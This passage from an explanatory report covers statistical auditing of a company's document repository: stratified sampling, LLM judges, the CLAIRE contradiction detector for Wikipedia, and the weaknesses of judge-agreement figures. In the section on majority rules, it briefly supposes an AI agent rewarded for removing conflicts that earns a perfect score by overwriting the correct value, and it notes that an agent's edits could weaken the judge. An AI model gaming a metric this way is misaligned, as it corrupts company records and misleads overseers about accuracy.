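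The audit of medical terms had the same problem on a larger scale. Martinelli and colleagues had a margin of 4.7 points overall, but the margins for their five groups ranged from 6 to 15 points. For terms about bacteria and the microbiome, they estimated an accuracy of 97.9% with a margin of 10.8 points, so the interval extends past 100%.

A company should therefore oversample policies if it will act on a separate figure for them, for instance because a false policy claim does more damage than a false project note. With 300 policy checks instead of 40, finding no errors would put the upper limit on the policy error rate at only about 1%, and at the true rate the auditor would expect to find six errors. If the company only wants the overall figure, the 260 extra checks add little, because policies make up only a tenth of the claims and the overall margin stays at about ±3.5 points.

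Oversampling makes it essential to weight each group's result by its share of the repository. About 586 of the 660 claims in the enlarged sample would be correct, giving an unweighted estimate of 88.8%. That is six points too high because policies now make up 45% of the sample. Weighting brings the estimate back to 82.8%.

Measuring a rare error rate precisely takes far more work than showing that it is low. To estimate the policies' 2% error rate to within a fifth of its value (1.6% to 2.4%), the auditor would have to check about 3,200 of the 10,000 policy claims. In a Reddit forum for legal advice, about 1.5% of visible comments were personal attacks. Wei and colleagues calculated that estimating that rate to within a fifth of its value would take 7,591 labels with a random sample and 5,027 with a stratified one.

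### Language models as direct estimators

Marchesin and colleagues first tested whether LLMs could replace the experts. They gave four open models every fact from three graphs and asked whether each fact was correct or incorrect. The prompt included six worked examples, but the models had no access to search or documents. The three graphs were NELL, the sports graph; a sample of DBpedia, which covers many subjects; and FactBench, whose false facts researchers had created deliberately.

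On DBpedia, DeepSeek-V3 accepted only 47% of the facts, although 85% were correct. It accepted 52% of the true facts (its sensitivity) and rejected 82% of the false ones (its specificity). Putting these numbers into the equation for judged accuracy gives 0.85 × 0.52 + 0.15 × 0.18, or about 0.47. The other three models gave estimates between 48% and 72%. GPT-4o, a larger commercial model, did no better than the open models on NELL and DBpedia.

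An estimate close to the truth could be just as misleading. Llama 3.1 put the accuracy of NELL at 88%, only three points below the true 91%. But its specificity was 43%, so it accepted more than half of the false facts. It also rejected 9% of the true ones, and the two kinds of error largely cancelled out. A company that compared only the totals would wrongly trust this judge to find false claims.

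All four models had a specificity of at least 77% on FactBench, but only one did on NELL. Deliberately altered facts seem easier to detect than errors that arise naturally. A company that tests a judge by inserting false statements into its documents may therefore overestimate how many real errors the judge will catch.

### Language models as a guide to sampling

The same verdicts were more useful for forming strata. Marchesin and colleagues averaged the four models' verdicts on each fact, then averaged these scores across all facts about the same entity. They sorted the entities by this average and divided them into at most ten strata. The audit began with a batch from every stratum. It then repeatedly chose a stratum with probability proportional to its number of facts, drew an entity from it, and checked up to three facts about that entity.

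The table shows the number of checks needed for a 5-point margin, averaged over 1,000 simulated audits. The audits without strata already used two-stage cluster sampling. The last column shows the result for ideal strata, which require knowing every entity's true accuracy and so are impossible in practice.

| Graph | True accuracy | Models' own estimates | Checks without strata | Checks with model strata | Checks with ideal strata |
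|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NELL | 91% | 68–88% | 116 | 54 | 42 |
| DBpedia | 85% | 47–72% | 224 | 195 | 46 |
| FactBench | 28% | 18–36% | 252 | 200 | 102 |

The savings were 54% on NELL, 13% on DBpedia and 21% on FactBench. They were smallest on DBpedia, where the models' scores were least informative. The strata there explained only 6% of the variation in accuracy between entities, compared with 35% on NELL. Results also varied between audits, with a standard deviation of 40 checks on NELL, so a company should not budget for exactly 54.

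The models' verdicts only sort facts into strata, so their errors cannot bias the estimate. The auditor counts the facts in each stratum to get its exact weight, and uses the experts' labels to estimate its accuracy. If a model puts true and false facts in the same stratum, that stratum needs more checks, but a random sample from it still gives an unbiased estimate of its accuracy. At worst, the strata usually save no checks. When formed from random verdicts, they needed 109 checks on NELL, 222 on DBpedia and 252 on FactBench, about the same as sampling without strata.

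In the example repository, the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. It accepts 79,680 claims, of which 93.5% are true, and rejects 20,320, of which 40.7% are true. The weighted average, 0.797 × 93.5% + 0.203 × 40.7%, is the true accuracy of 82.8%, while the judge's own score is 79.7%. An audit with these two strata needs about 150 checks for a 5-point margin, compared with 202 for strata by document type. If an agent's edits then lowered the judge's specificity to 40%, judged accuracy would rise, but the audit's estimate would still centre on 82.8%, and the audit would need about 197 checks for the same margin.

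Wei and colleagues make the same argument about content moderation. They trained a classifier to recognise personal attacks in one Reddit forum and used it to form strata in six others. This stratification reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%, even though the six forums differed from the one used for training.

However, the stopping rule can itself bias the estimates. Averaged over 1,000 audits, the estimates with model strata were 92% for NELL and 87% for DBpedia, against true values of 91% and 85%. Marchesin and colleagues regard these differences as minimal, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a two-point gap over so many audits. A likely cause is that an audit that finds few errors early has a narrow interval and stops, while one that finds more errors continues. A company that wants to compare accuracy between years can avoid this bias by fixing the number of checks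 in advance.

Running all four models on DBpedia cost about $7, while the expert labels cost $3,340, assuming three experts per fact at $5.71 each. For graphs of 20 million facts, the researchers had the LLMs grade 50,000 facts for $34, then trained small models on those verdicts to grade the rest. The resulting strata reduced the number of expert checks by 8% to 15%. These graphs contained errors the researchers had inserted, so the savings could differ for natural errors.

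### Applying the method to internal documents

The four models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones would probably grade public facts better, especially with access to search, but it is less clear how much this would help with internal documents, where a model can often check only whether a claim has support. The model's verdicts could still form useful strata if the claims it rejects are false more often than those it accepts. A pilot sample would show whether this is the case.

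Facts in a knowledge graph are also short, and the experts could often check them against public sources. Checking an internal claim may require searching through contracts or talking to the person who runs the process. At 25 seconds each, 400 checks take less than three hours, but they would take 100 hours if each took 15 minutes, which is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, reducing an audit from 219 checks to 150 would save about 17 hours.

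Grouping claims by the person who can settle them may save even more time. Suppose it takes 30 minutes to find and reach the right person, and 5 minutes to settle each claim. Asking 400 people about one claim each takes 233 hours, while asking 80 people about five claims each takes 73. But claims that one person can settle may share the same errors, so the second audit would have a wider margin of error. If that person also wrote the page, they may repeat the mistake, so the auditor should ask for evidence, such as a payroll record.

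Gao and colleagues developed methods for re-auditing a graph as it grows, which keep the labels from the previous audit and sample the new facts. These methods reduced the work of a new audit by up to 80%, but they considered only the addition of facts and assumed that old labels remained valid. In a company, a claim can become false without anyone editing it, for example when a supplier changes its prices. An auditor who reuses last year's labels should first re-check a random sample of them, and discard the labels for any group in which many have changed.

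## Wikipedia: searching a whole collection for statements that contradict each other

A consistency check can cover a whole collection, including the 99,600 claims in the example repository that an expert audit of 400 leaves unchecked. Wikipedia is a good place to test this method because it is very large, its editors can't know everything written about their subject on other pages, and anyone can inspect the results. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, describe CLAIRE, a system that searches the English Wikipedia for contradictions and passes them to people to confirm. Using it, the Stanford researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of the facts in Wikipedia contradict another fact there. The share of facts that are false could be lower than this or much higher.

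### Why software can't compare every pair

The simplest consistency check would compare each claim with every other claim. A collection of n claims has n × (n − 1) / 2 pairs, so the 100,000 claims in the example repository make about 5 billion pairs. At one second per pair, a language model would take about 158 years to check them all. Even if it wrongly reported a contradiction in only one pair in a million, it would produce about 5,000 false reports.

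Nearly all of these pairs concern unrelated subjects, such as parking and pensions. A practical system therefore first uses a search tool to find a few passages on the same subject as each claim, and the language model compares the claim only with those. With 20 passages per claim, the 100,000 claims need 2 million comparisons.

The system misses any conflict that the search doesn't retrieve. Sun and colleagues measured retrieval in their simulated company's files, though for question answering rather than consistency checks. For 20 questions about documents that contradicted each other, keyword search found 82.5% of the relevant documents, and search by similarity of meaning found 55%. Across all questions, both methods found a smaller share of the relevant documents as the collection grew from 5,000 documents to about 512,000. Sun and colleagues suggest that similarity search did worse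 partly because its models are trained on public text, which contains few project codenames or internal acronyms.

A model can also overlook a contradiction in passages it has already been given. In *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 309 cases, each a question with passages that contradicted each other. DeepSeek-R1 did best, recognising the conflict in 44.3% of cases, while GPT-4.1 did so in 18.5%. All 13 models recognised more conflicts in the cases where the instructions covered how to handle evidence, but other differences between those cases and the rest may have contributed. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, it seems unwise to assume that a model answering staff questions will also report contradictions.

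### How CLAIRE checks a claim

CLAIRE first has a language model split the text into short, self-contained claims. For example, Wikipedia's article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer mentioned that Lúcio Costa received a commission in 1936, "at 29". One of the resulting claims is that Costa was 29 years old in 1936.

An agent then searches the rest of Wikipedia for evidence against the claim. It can take up to ten steps, choosing each one based on what it has found so far, and each search returns 15 passages. To check the claim about Costa, it needs his date of birth, which his own article gives as 27 February 1902. That makes him 34 for most of 1936, so the two articles conflict even though no sentence in one directly contradicts a sentence in the other.

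The agent keeps searching after it finds a passage that agrees with the claim. Ordinary fact-checking software usually stops there, because it treats the collection as consistent. Semnani and colleagues give the example of François de Bourbon-Montpensier, who received the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. One article has the correct year, but a table in another dates the title's creation 23 years earlier. Software that stopped at the first article would accept the claim without finding the table.

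Many apparent conflicts come from confusing two things with the same name. CLAIRE has a tool that looks up people, events or organisations with similar names and summarises how they differ. It helps in cases like that of the two Jonathan Brownings, a father and son in a family of American gunmakers. One article gives the son's year of birth as 1859, and another gives the father's as 1805. Another tool explains unfamiliar terms, such as the tie-break rules in tennis. In the researchers' tests, CLAIRE performed best with both tools.

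Next, the language model gives the claim an inconsistency score from 0 (no conflict) to 1 (certain conflict). Its instructions include worked examples. In one, a claim names Bangkok as the capital of Thailand. The score should be 0.8 to 0.9 if another document names Phuket, but 0.2 to 0.4 if the document uses Bangkok's Thai name, or zero if a note explains that the names are equivalent. Another example assigns about 0.8 to two English translations of one Korean song title. The paper later lists translated titles among CLAIRE's false alarms, so the instructions may have caused some of those errors.

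Finally, a person reads the evidence and decides whether the claims conflict. CLAIRE doesn't search the article that contains the claim, so it can't find contradictions within a single article.

### How often Wikipedia contradicts itself

Semnani and colleagues drew 700 claims at random from a copy of Wikipedia saved on 1 November 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them, and people confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample. The margin of error is 1.7 points at 99% confidence, or 1.3 points at the usual 95%. For the whole encyclopaedia, the 99% interval of 1.6% to 5.0% corresponds to between 37.6 million and 121.9 million claims.

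The researchers call 3.3% a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed conflicts among the 656 claims it didn't flag. If it found 60% of all conflicts, the true rate would be 5.5%. But 3.3% is an estimate based on only 23 cases, so after allowing for chance, the sample supports a minimum of about 1.6%.

The paper also gives rates by subject, from 17.7% for history to 5.6% for mathematics. These are hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 3.3%, since even the lowest is higher. They may be each subject's share of the flagged claims, which would partly reflect how much of Wikipedia is about each subject.

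The same method found conflicts in two datasets that researchers use to test language models. In AmbigQA, whose questions should each have one answer, 4.0% of the answers contradicted something else in Wikipedia. FEVEROUS contains claims that annotators compared with Wikipedia, and 7.3% of those they marked as supported also had evidence against them. The annotators could have marked the same claims as refuted if they had used a different page as evidence. Similarly, if an LLM judge receives a single company document, its verdict may depend on which document the search returned.

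To see what kinds of conflict occur, the researchers built a second collection, WikiCollide, with 331 confirmed contradictions. More than half involved numbers.

| Kind of conflict | Share | Invented example from a company |
|---|---:|---|
| Numbers that differ by one | 23.0% | 12 regional offices or 13 |
| Other numbers | 31.7% | A refund limit of $500 or $5,000 |
| Logic | 17.5% | Travel needs approval, or staff may book it themselves |
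| Definitions | 10.6% | An "active customer" bought something this year, or this month |
| Dates, durations and order | 7.9% | Training comes before system access, or after it |
| Names of people, organisations or places | 6.0% | Two different suppliers of the same part |
| Categories | 2.1% | A product counts as hardware, or as a service |
| Locations | 1.2% | The warehouse is north of the river, or south of it |

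### How well CLAIRE separates conflicts from harmless differences

WikiCollide also serves as a test for automatic checkers. Its claims come from 10,000 passages in articles that Wikipedia's editors consider especially important. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, split the passages into 89,300 claims, and a simple automatic filter kept the 1,880 that seemed most likely to conflict with something. Nearly half of these misrepresented their source paragraph because of mistakes in splitting the text, and people removed them, which left 955. For the same reason, a company should check the original sentence before it asks anyone to investigate a contradiction.

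On the half of WikiCollide reserved for the final test, CLAIRE's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 75.1%. AUROC is the probability that a checker gives a randomly chosen inconsistent claim a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one. CLAIRE therefore ranked about one in four such pairs in the wrong order. Random scores would give an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect ranking would give 100%.

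A simpler system, which searched once and then asked the model for a score, reached 73.0%. With 478 test claims, the margin of error for each figure is roughly ±4.5 points, so CLAIRE's small lead may be due to chance. When the researchers turned the scores into yes-or-no verdicts, CLAIRE was right for 69.3% of the claims, compared with 59% for a checker that called every claim consistent.

These results are weak evidence about conflicts that are hard to find. If 3.3% of the 89,300 claims conflicted with something, there would be about 2,900 conflicts, but the filter kept only 1,880 candidates, of which 331 were real. Important articles may well be more consistent than average, or the filter may have discarded many real conflicts. If it did, WikiCollide contains mostly conflicts that a simple search can find, and CLAIRE's score on it would overstate how well it finds the rest.

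### The study with Wikipedia editors

The researchers also asked eight experienced editors to spend 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in each of two articles. With one article, the editors used CLAIRE as a browser extension that highlighted suspicious claims and linked to the evidence. With the other, they could use any other tools, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE, and seven of the eight said they felt more confident identifying them.

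The likely reason is that CLAIRE did the searching. One editor wrote that finding articles with overlapping information was among the harder parts of working without it. But eight people is a small sample, and the researchers had chosen articles they already knew contained several inconsistencies. On a typical page, editors would spend more of their time on false alarms. Even in this study, one editor was annoyed by how often the tool was wrong. It had treated "Georgian" and "Palladian" as mutually exclusive architectural styles and so flagged a whole list of buildings.

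### What a contradiction rate says about accuracy

Suppose one page in a company gives the wrong refund limit and ten pages give the right one. All eleven claims conflict with at least one other, but only one is false. If someone had instead copied the same wrong limit onto ten pages and no page had the right one, all ten claims would be false and none would conflict.

When claims about the same fact disagree, at most one of the values can be true, so the number of false claims is at least the total minus the number that share the most common value. Of the eleven claims about the refund limit, at least one is false, and all eleven may be. Wikipedia's 3.3% can't be converted into an error rate because it includes any true claims in each conflict and leaves out false claims that nothing contradicts.

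The contradiction rate also depends on how often a collection repeats itself. Suppose each fact appears on m pages, each page is right with probability a, and the pages make their mistakes independently and never make the same one. A claim then avoids conflict only if all m pages are right, so for two or more pages

contradiction rate = 1 − aᵐ.

| Pages that state each fact | Accuracy | Contradiction rate |
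|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 95% | 0% |
| 2 | 95% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 95% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 95% | 40.1% |

This is why inconsistent entries became more common as researchers compared more insurers' directories. It also makes the contradiction rate a poor measure of progress. Merging duplicate pages will lower the rate even if the company corrects nothing, and adding a second, independent description of each product will raise it.

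In the example repository, 17,200 of the 100,000 claims are false. Suppose 40,000 of the claims form pairs that state the same fact, are as accurate as the rest, and have independent errors. About 6,300 of the 20,000 pairs would conflict, and they would contain 6,880 false claims. Even a perfect consistency check would find only 40% of the errors, because the other 10,320 false claims have no second statement to contradict them. If half of the pairs were copies, the share would fall to 20%.

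### Why majority and date are poor ways to settle a conflict

Semnani and colleagues say that correcting a contradiction requires consulting the original sources. This takes time, so a company may prefer an automatic rule, such as keeping the value that appears on most pages. Suppose eleven pages state a refund limit, and the finance team has updated only one of them since the limit changed. Ten claims are false, and all eleven are in conflict. The rule would replace the one correct value, leaving eleven false claims and no conflicts. The next consistency check would find nothing, and an agent rewarded for removing conflicts would get a perfect score.

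Agreement among a majority of pages is useful if the information on each page was obtained independently. When three independent pages are each right 80% of the time, and each page is either right or wrong, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. But company pages are often copied from each other, and ten copies of one email are no better evidence than the email itself.

Keeping the newest value works better for facts that change, if the date shows when someone last checked the fact. Usually it shows only when someone last edited the page. If an employee corrects the spelling on an old page, its outdated refund limit can appear to be the newest one in the collection. Keeping the newest value can also select a draft of next year's policy over the policy in force.

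*LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025), a paper on contradictions in legal documents, separates conflicts that public evidence can settle from those that it can't. If one clause requires 30 days' notice to end a contract and another requires 90, a law that prescribes 90 days would settle it. Without such a law, someone has to find out what the parties agreed. Most conflicts in a company's own documents probably need that kind of inquiry, since no outside source records facts such as which refund limit the finance team applies. Whoever settles one should note the evidence and correct every copy, or the old value may win the next vote.

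### Contradictions in company documents

Semnani and colleagues tested CLAIRE only on Wikipedia. Company documents often differ for good reasons, because they describe different offices, product versions and years. CLAIRE raised some of its false alarms because it compared statements about different periods, mistook rounded numbers for errors, or confused what someone intended with what they did. Company documents can cause the same mistakes. For example, a plan to launch a product in May doesn't contradict a report that it launched in July.

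In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to find contradictions within the privacy policies of ten popular Android apps. They ran each model with a short prompt and with a longer one that defined a contradiction. Two of the researchers checked the 120 reported contradictions and found that 18 were real and 102 were false alarms. They counted borderline cases as false alarms, so a more lenient reader might have accepted more.

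One real contradiction was in TikTok's policy, which ruled out sharing personal information for a particular kind of targeted advertising but elsewhere allowed sharing with business partners for purposes that included advertising. A typical false alarm came from WhatsApp's policy, which named an Irish company as the provider for European users and a US company as the contact for privacy questions. The model apparently flagged a conflict because the two company names differed.

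Defining a contradiction in the prompt raised the share of reported contradictions that were real from 9.1% to 26.3% for GPT-5.2 and from 17.1% to 25.0% for Gemini. It also reduced the number GPT-5.2 reported from 44 to 19. Two older tools built for this task found no real contradictions. One reported five, all false, and the other rejected those five and found none of its own.

A company can avoid many false alarms by recording the scope of each claim before comparing it with others. The scope includes the place, the product version, the dates the claim applies, and whether the document is a draft. Two claims conflict only if their scopes overlap. The different leave allowances in Dublin and Toronto would then be flagged only if the office was missing from one of the pages.

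CLAIRE's tool for explaining terms relies on what the language model learned in training, which wouldn't include a company's codenames. The company would have to supply a glossary and keep it correct.

Reviewing the flags could take more time than running the software. If CLAIRE flagged claims in the example repository as often as it did in Wikipedia, people would have to review about 6,300 flagged claims. Annotators for WikiCollide took an average of 6.5 minutes per claim. At that pace, the review would take about 680 hours, and about half of the flags would be false. At the rate of false reports in the privacy-policy study, reviewers would read almost seven reports for each real contradiction. A company that only wants to know its contradiction rate can check a random sample instead. If a sample of 700 claims produced 44 flags, reviewing them would take less than five hours.

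### Planting errors to measure what a checker misses

Nobody knows how many contradictions a real collection contains, so it is hard to tell what share a checker finds. One solution is to insert some deliberately and count how many the checker reports. Mantravadi and colleagues did this with 50 documents they generated for Aerodyne Systems, a fictional aerospace company. They planted some contradictions within single documents and others between two. A language model chose an important statement, wrote another that contradicted it, and worked the second into the text. Human reviewers noticed only 43% of the contradictions.

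The researchers then tested three automatic checkers. To avoid comparing every pair of sentences, they compared each sentence only with the five most similar candidates. The first checker classified these pairs with a small model trained to recognise contradictions, the second used GPT-4o, and the third combined their results.

| Checker | Within a document: flags that were real | Within a document: conflicts found | Between documents: flags that were real | Between documents: conflicts found |
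|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small model | 37% | 82% | 16% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 76% | 32% | 88% |
| Combined | 90% | 90% | 66% | 77% |

All three checkers raised more false alarms when they compared different documents, which is the harder and more useful task for a company. The shares of conflicts found are probably too high, because the researchers counted only the planted contradictions and any others that a checker had flagged and people had confirmed. The count left out any accidental contradiction that all three checkers missed.

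Planted contradictions may also be easier to detect than natural ones, just as deliberate errors seemed easier to detect in the knowledge graphs. The prompt required blunt, confident statements and banned words such as "however" and "may", while real documents are often vague. A checker that misses many planted contradictions will probably miss many real ones, but doing well on planted contradictions is weaker evidence that it will find real ones.

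A fair test must also consider whether the checker points to the right sentences. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, note that a correct verdict of "inconsistent" is little use if nobody can see why. They also measure how many of the listed sentences are relevant, because a checker that listed every sentence would always include the right ones. Their method removes the suspicious sentences from the document and searches the remaining text again, until the model finds nothing more. The model then reviews the full list and drops sentences it no longer considers inconsistent. The method found the planted evidence more reliably than the other prompting methods they tried.

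A company can also estimate what it misses by running two different checkers. Suppose one finds 30 real contradictions, the other finds 20, and 10 are on both lists. The second checker found a third of the first one's contradictions. If it also found a third of all contradictions, the total is about 60, and the two checkers together missed 20. This estimate will be too low if both checkers tend to miss the same contradictions. In the privacy-policy study, 15 of the 18 real contradictions came from only one combination of model and prompt, so the ten policies probably contained others that no combination found.

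To run its own test, a company should plant errors in a separate copy of its documents so that no employee acts on them. It could also use a public collection, such as the support articles released with *WixQA* (2025), a benchmark for systems that answer customers' questions. The planted errors should include false claims that contradict another page, false claims about facts that appear nowhere else, and false claims copied onto every page that mentions the fact. If the checker finds 76 of 100 planted contradictions, its detection rate is 76%, with a margin of error of about 8 points. It should find almost none of the isolated or copied errors. If it reports many of them, it may be relying on something other than the documents, such as traces of how the false claims were written.

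## Business document review by a language model: what agreement with experts shows and hides

A consistency check can't detect a false claim that nothing else in the collection contradicts. An LLM judge grades claims one at a time, so it can reject a false claim even if it appears only once. The usual evidence that such a judge works is how often it agrees with experts. *AI Agents-as-Judge* (Dasgupta and Shankar, 2025) reported 95% agreement for a system that reviews business documents. But when most claims in a collection are true, a judge can agree with experts on nearly all of them without detecting any errors.

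### The system and its test

Dasgupta and Shankar, of the consulting firm Accenture, built a prototype in which several AI agents review a document together. Software first splits the document into the sections of its template, such as "Business Needs" and "Assumptions". One agent checks whether each section follows the template, and others check facts, redundancy, wording and completeness. The agents return scores, comments and lists of missing elements in a fixed format so a program can combine them. An agent that is unsure can consult another agent or pass the section to a person. The agents can also look things up in databases and on webpages, but Dasgupta and Shankar don't say whether the agents did so in the test.

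The test compared the agents with human reviewers on 50 structured documents of five to seven pages.

| Measure | AI agents | Human reviewers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Facts validated correctly | 86% | 98% |
| Consistency | 99% | 92% |
| Error rate | 2% | 4% |
| Time per document | 2.5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Agreement with experts | 95% | – |

Dasgupta and Shankar's abstract includes the results from every row except the one about facts, the only row on which the agents did worse.

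Several of the figures are hard to reconcile. The human reviewers validated 98% of the facts correctly and the agents 86%, but the humans had twice the error rate, so the error rate must count something other than wrong verdicts on facts. The 95% agreement between humans and agents can't refer to verdicts on facts either. If the agents had given the same verdict as the humans on 95% of the facts, they would have been right about at least 93%, not 86%. The agreement figure may cover all the checks, including easy ones such as whether a section is missing.

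The paper uses "consistency" in two senses. In the test plan, it means that repeated reviews of a document give the same score, while in the results it means that terms, figures and cross-references match within a document. These are very different, since a judge can give the same score every time by repeating the same mistake. If the consistency figure counts documents, 92% of 50 is 46 and 99% is 49.5, so the agents lead by three or four documents, which could be due to chance. If the agreement rate also counts documents, its 95% interval runs from about 85% to 98%.

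Dasgupta and Shankar treat human reviews as the gold standard, so it is unclear what standard they graded the humans against. They don't say how many reviewers they used or how they chose the documents, and they name GPT-4 and Llama 2 only as examples of models that could run the system. The human reviewers may also have checked plausibility more than truth. If a six-page document makes 120 claims, a 30-minute review leaves 15 seconds for each. In that time a reviewer can read a claim and notice that it looks odd, but can rarely trace it to a contract or a payroll record.

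In the test, a prototype reviewed 50 documents with a strict format about 12 times as fast as people did, but it was worse at validating facts. A company could reasonably try such a system for finding missing sections and mismatched terms. Dasgupta and Shankar don't report how many claims in the documents were false or how many of those the agents rejected, so we don't know what share of false claims the system would detect.

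### Why agreement can be high when a judge detects nothing

The rate at which a judge agrees with experts depends on the documents as well as on the judge:

agreement = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × specificity.

In the example repository, 98% of the policy claims are true. A judge that accepts every claim therefore agrees with the experts on 98% of them but misses all 200 false ones.

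A more useful judge can agree with the experts less often. For example, a judge with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60% rejects 120 of the 200 false policy claims, but it also rejects 490 true ones, and its agreement with the experts falls to 94.3%. A company that chose its judge by agreement on policies would choose the judge that accepts everything.

| Group | Agreement if the judge accepts everything | Agreement at 95% sensitivity and 60% specificity | Cohen's kappa at 95% and 60% |
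|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Policies | 98.0% | 94.3% | 0.27 |
| Products and procedures | 90.0% | 91.5% | 0.54 |
| Project notes | 70.0% | 84.5% | 0.60 |
| All | 82.8% | 89.0% | 0.59 |

Cohen's kappa, in the last column, corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is the agreement the judge and the experts would reach if each kept their own overall share of acceptances but assigned them at random. For a judge that accepts everything, observed and expected agreement are equal, so kappa is zero. Kappa is therefore a better safeguard than raw agreement, but it varies with the documents. The judge in the table has the same error rates in every group, yet its kappa ranges from 0.27 to 0.60.

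Youden's index (J), defined as sensitivity + specificity − 1, avoids this problem. It is zero for a judge that accepts everything and 0.55 for the other judge in every group. But estimating it still requires enough false claims. A random sample of 400 policy claims would contain about eight false ones, too few to distinguish a specificity of 60% from one of 30%.

Whether a language model passes as a judge can depend on how agreement is measured. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) compares four recent LLM judges with human labels on reports about humanitarian emergencies. All four reached the planned threshold of 0.7 on raw agreement, but only Gemini 3.7 Flash also reached it on kappa. All four passed because the researchers' scoring code applied the threshold to raw agreement.

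High agreement can also hide a large bias in the total. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested how well language models answer questions about statutes. Two of the researchers checked an LLM judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers. They had the official answer and the relevant legal texts for each question.

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

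The judge agreed with the human raters on 88.3% of the answers. It accepted 85% of the answers they marked right (its sensitivity) and rejected 97% of those they marked wrong (its specificity). Its verdicts would give an accuracy of 62%, compared with 72% according to the raters. A judge with the same agreement rate that mostly erred by accepting wrong answers would have overstated accuracy by about as much. Anyone who publishes an agreement rate should therefore also publish how many right and wrong answers the judge accepted and rejected.

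### Facts the judge cannot know and sources that are out of date

One of Dasgupta and Shankar's examples is an "Assumptions" section stating that all user data is current and that all team members have access rights. In their sample output, the agent gives it 4 out of 5 and notes that it doesn't mention risk factors. That is a reasonable score for completeness, which was the only thing the prompt covered besides the template. But the agent would have to check the database to find out whether the data is current.

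*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how much LLM judges depend on what they already know by comparing their verdicts with human labels on 1,200 LLM answers, many to questions about business and finance. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the paper, the judges did poorly on questions they could not answer themselves. Giving them a human-written reference answer greatly improved their agreement with the human labels.

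This matters more for internal facts than for finance, because public text rarely contains internal facts. If a page gives a refund limit as $5,000 when it is actually $500, both numbers look plausible. A judge that accepts plausible claims will accept either, so its specificity for such facts may be close to zero even if it does well on public facts. A company that tests its judge on general business questions could easily miss this.

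People sometimes can't settle a claim either. In the dataset published with *No Free Labels*, human graders could answer "Not sure". For a question about how to compute the standard deviation of a two-stock portfolio, what appears to be the same GPT-4o answer received one "Incorrect" label and two "Not sure" labels. A company should keep a "Not sure" category in its own audits, because forcing experts to give a verdict would make their doubts look like errors by the judge. It should also report the range of possible accuracy, as with the doctors' offices that nobody could reach by phone.

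Supplying the judge with a reference solves the problem only if the reference is true. Suppose the facts behind 5,000 claims in the example repository changed in January, and staff have since updated half of those claims. A judge that compares every claim with December's records will reject the 2,500 updated claims and accept the 2,500 outdated ones. All 5,000 verdicts are wrong, but the two kinds of mistake cancel out in the total score. Someone who changed the rejected claims to match December's records would replace true claims with false ones.

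Agreement with experts won't reveal this if the experts use the same December records. A company can store the date of each reference with the judge's verdict, so that it knows which verdicts to discard when a rule changes.

### Omissions and specialist questions

A judge that grades the claims on a page can miss what the page leaves out. "Staff may book business-class flights" can be true and still mislead readers if the page doesn't say that a director must approve them. Dasgupta and Shankar's completeness agent can detect a missing section when the template requires one, but the template doesn't list every exception to a travel rule.

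Graders can treat the same omission very differently. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners and three LLM judges graded the same Thai bar exam essays. One essay reached an acceptable conclusion but never named Section 1023/1, a good-faith exception that decided the case. The examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8 points. The examiner who gave it 1 considered the omission nearly fatal, while another thought the essay had relied on the provision implicitly. The LLM judges gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6. They noted the missing citation but placed the essay in the tier for correct answers with acceptable reasoning.

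No examiner gave the essay a mark near the middle, but their average was 5.3, close to the LLMs' 5.7. Comparing only the averages would hide the examiners' disagreement and make the LLMs look almost exactly right. This one essay may not be typical, but it shows why a company should decide how to grade omissions before it tests a judge. In *Beyond Case Law*, the judge was stricter than people, sometimes marking an answer as incorrect for being too vague when they accepted it as consistent with the facts.

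Choosing a language model as a judge is also harder when experts disagree for good reasons. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) examines the common practice of reducing several people's ratings to a single "gold" label, which hides their disagreement when an item is ambiguous. In the paper's experiments, judges chosen this way performed up to 34% worse than judges chosen by other methods. In a company, averaging two experts' answers could hide that one described the written procedure and the other described what staff do.

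Evidence from another specialist exam is less favourable to LLM judges. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), three language models took the qualifying exam for the Polish board that hears appeals about public contracts. Experienced board members and another LLM graded the answers, and the LLM's grades differed substantially from the board members' grades. The models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but Dasgupta and Shankar also found that their agents missed context and specialist detail. An expert sample should therefore include enough claims from each specialist field to test the judge in that field, because a good result on travel policies is weak evidence that the judge can assess claims about customs law.

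Language models can misapply even simple rules. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) describes a judge that looked for evidence of communication skills in job advertisements. The prompt said that a single mention of mentoring counted only if the advertisement elaborated on it or gave other signs of communication. The judge sometimes applied this rule inconsistently, even after the researchers refined the prompt. A model could make similar mistakes when applying a company's definition of an "active customer".

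### Style, length and the judge's own writing

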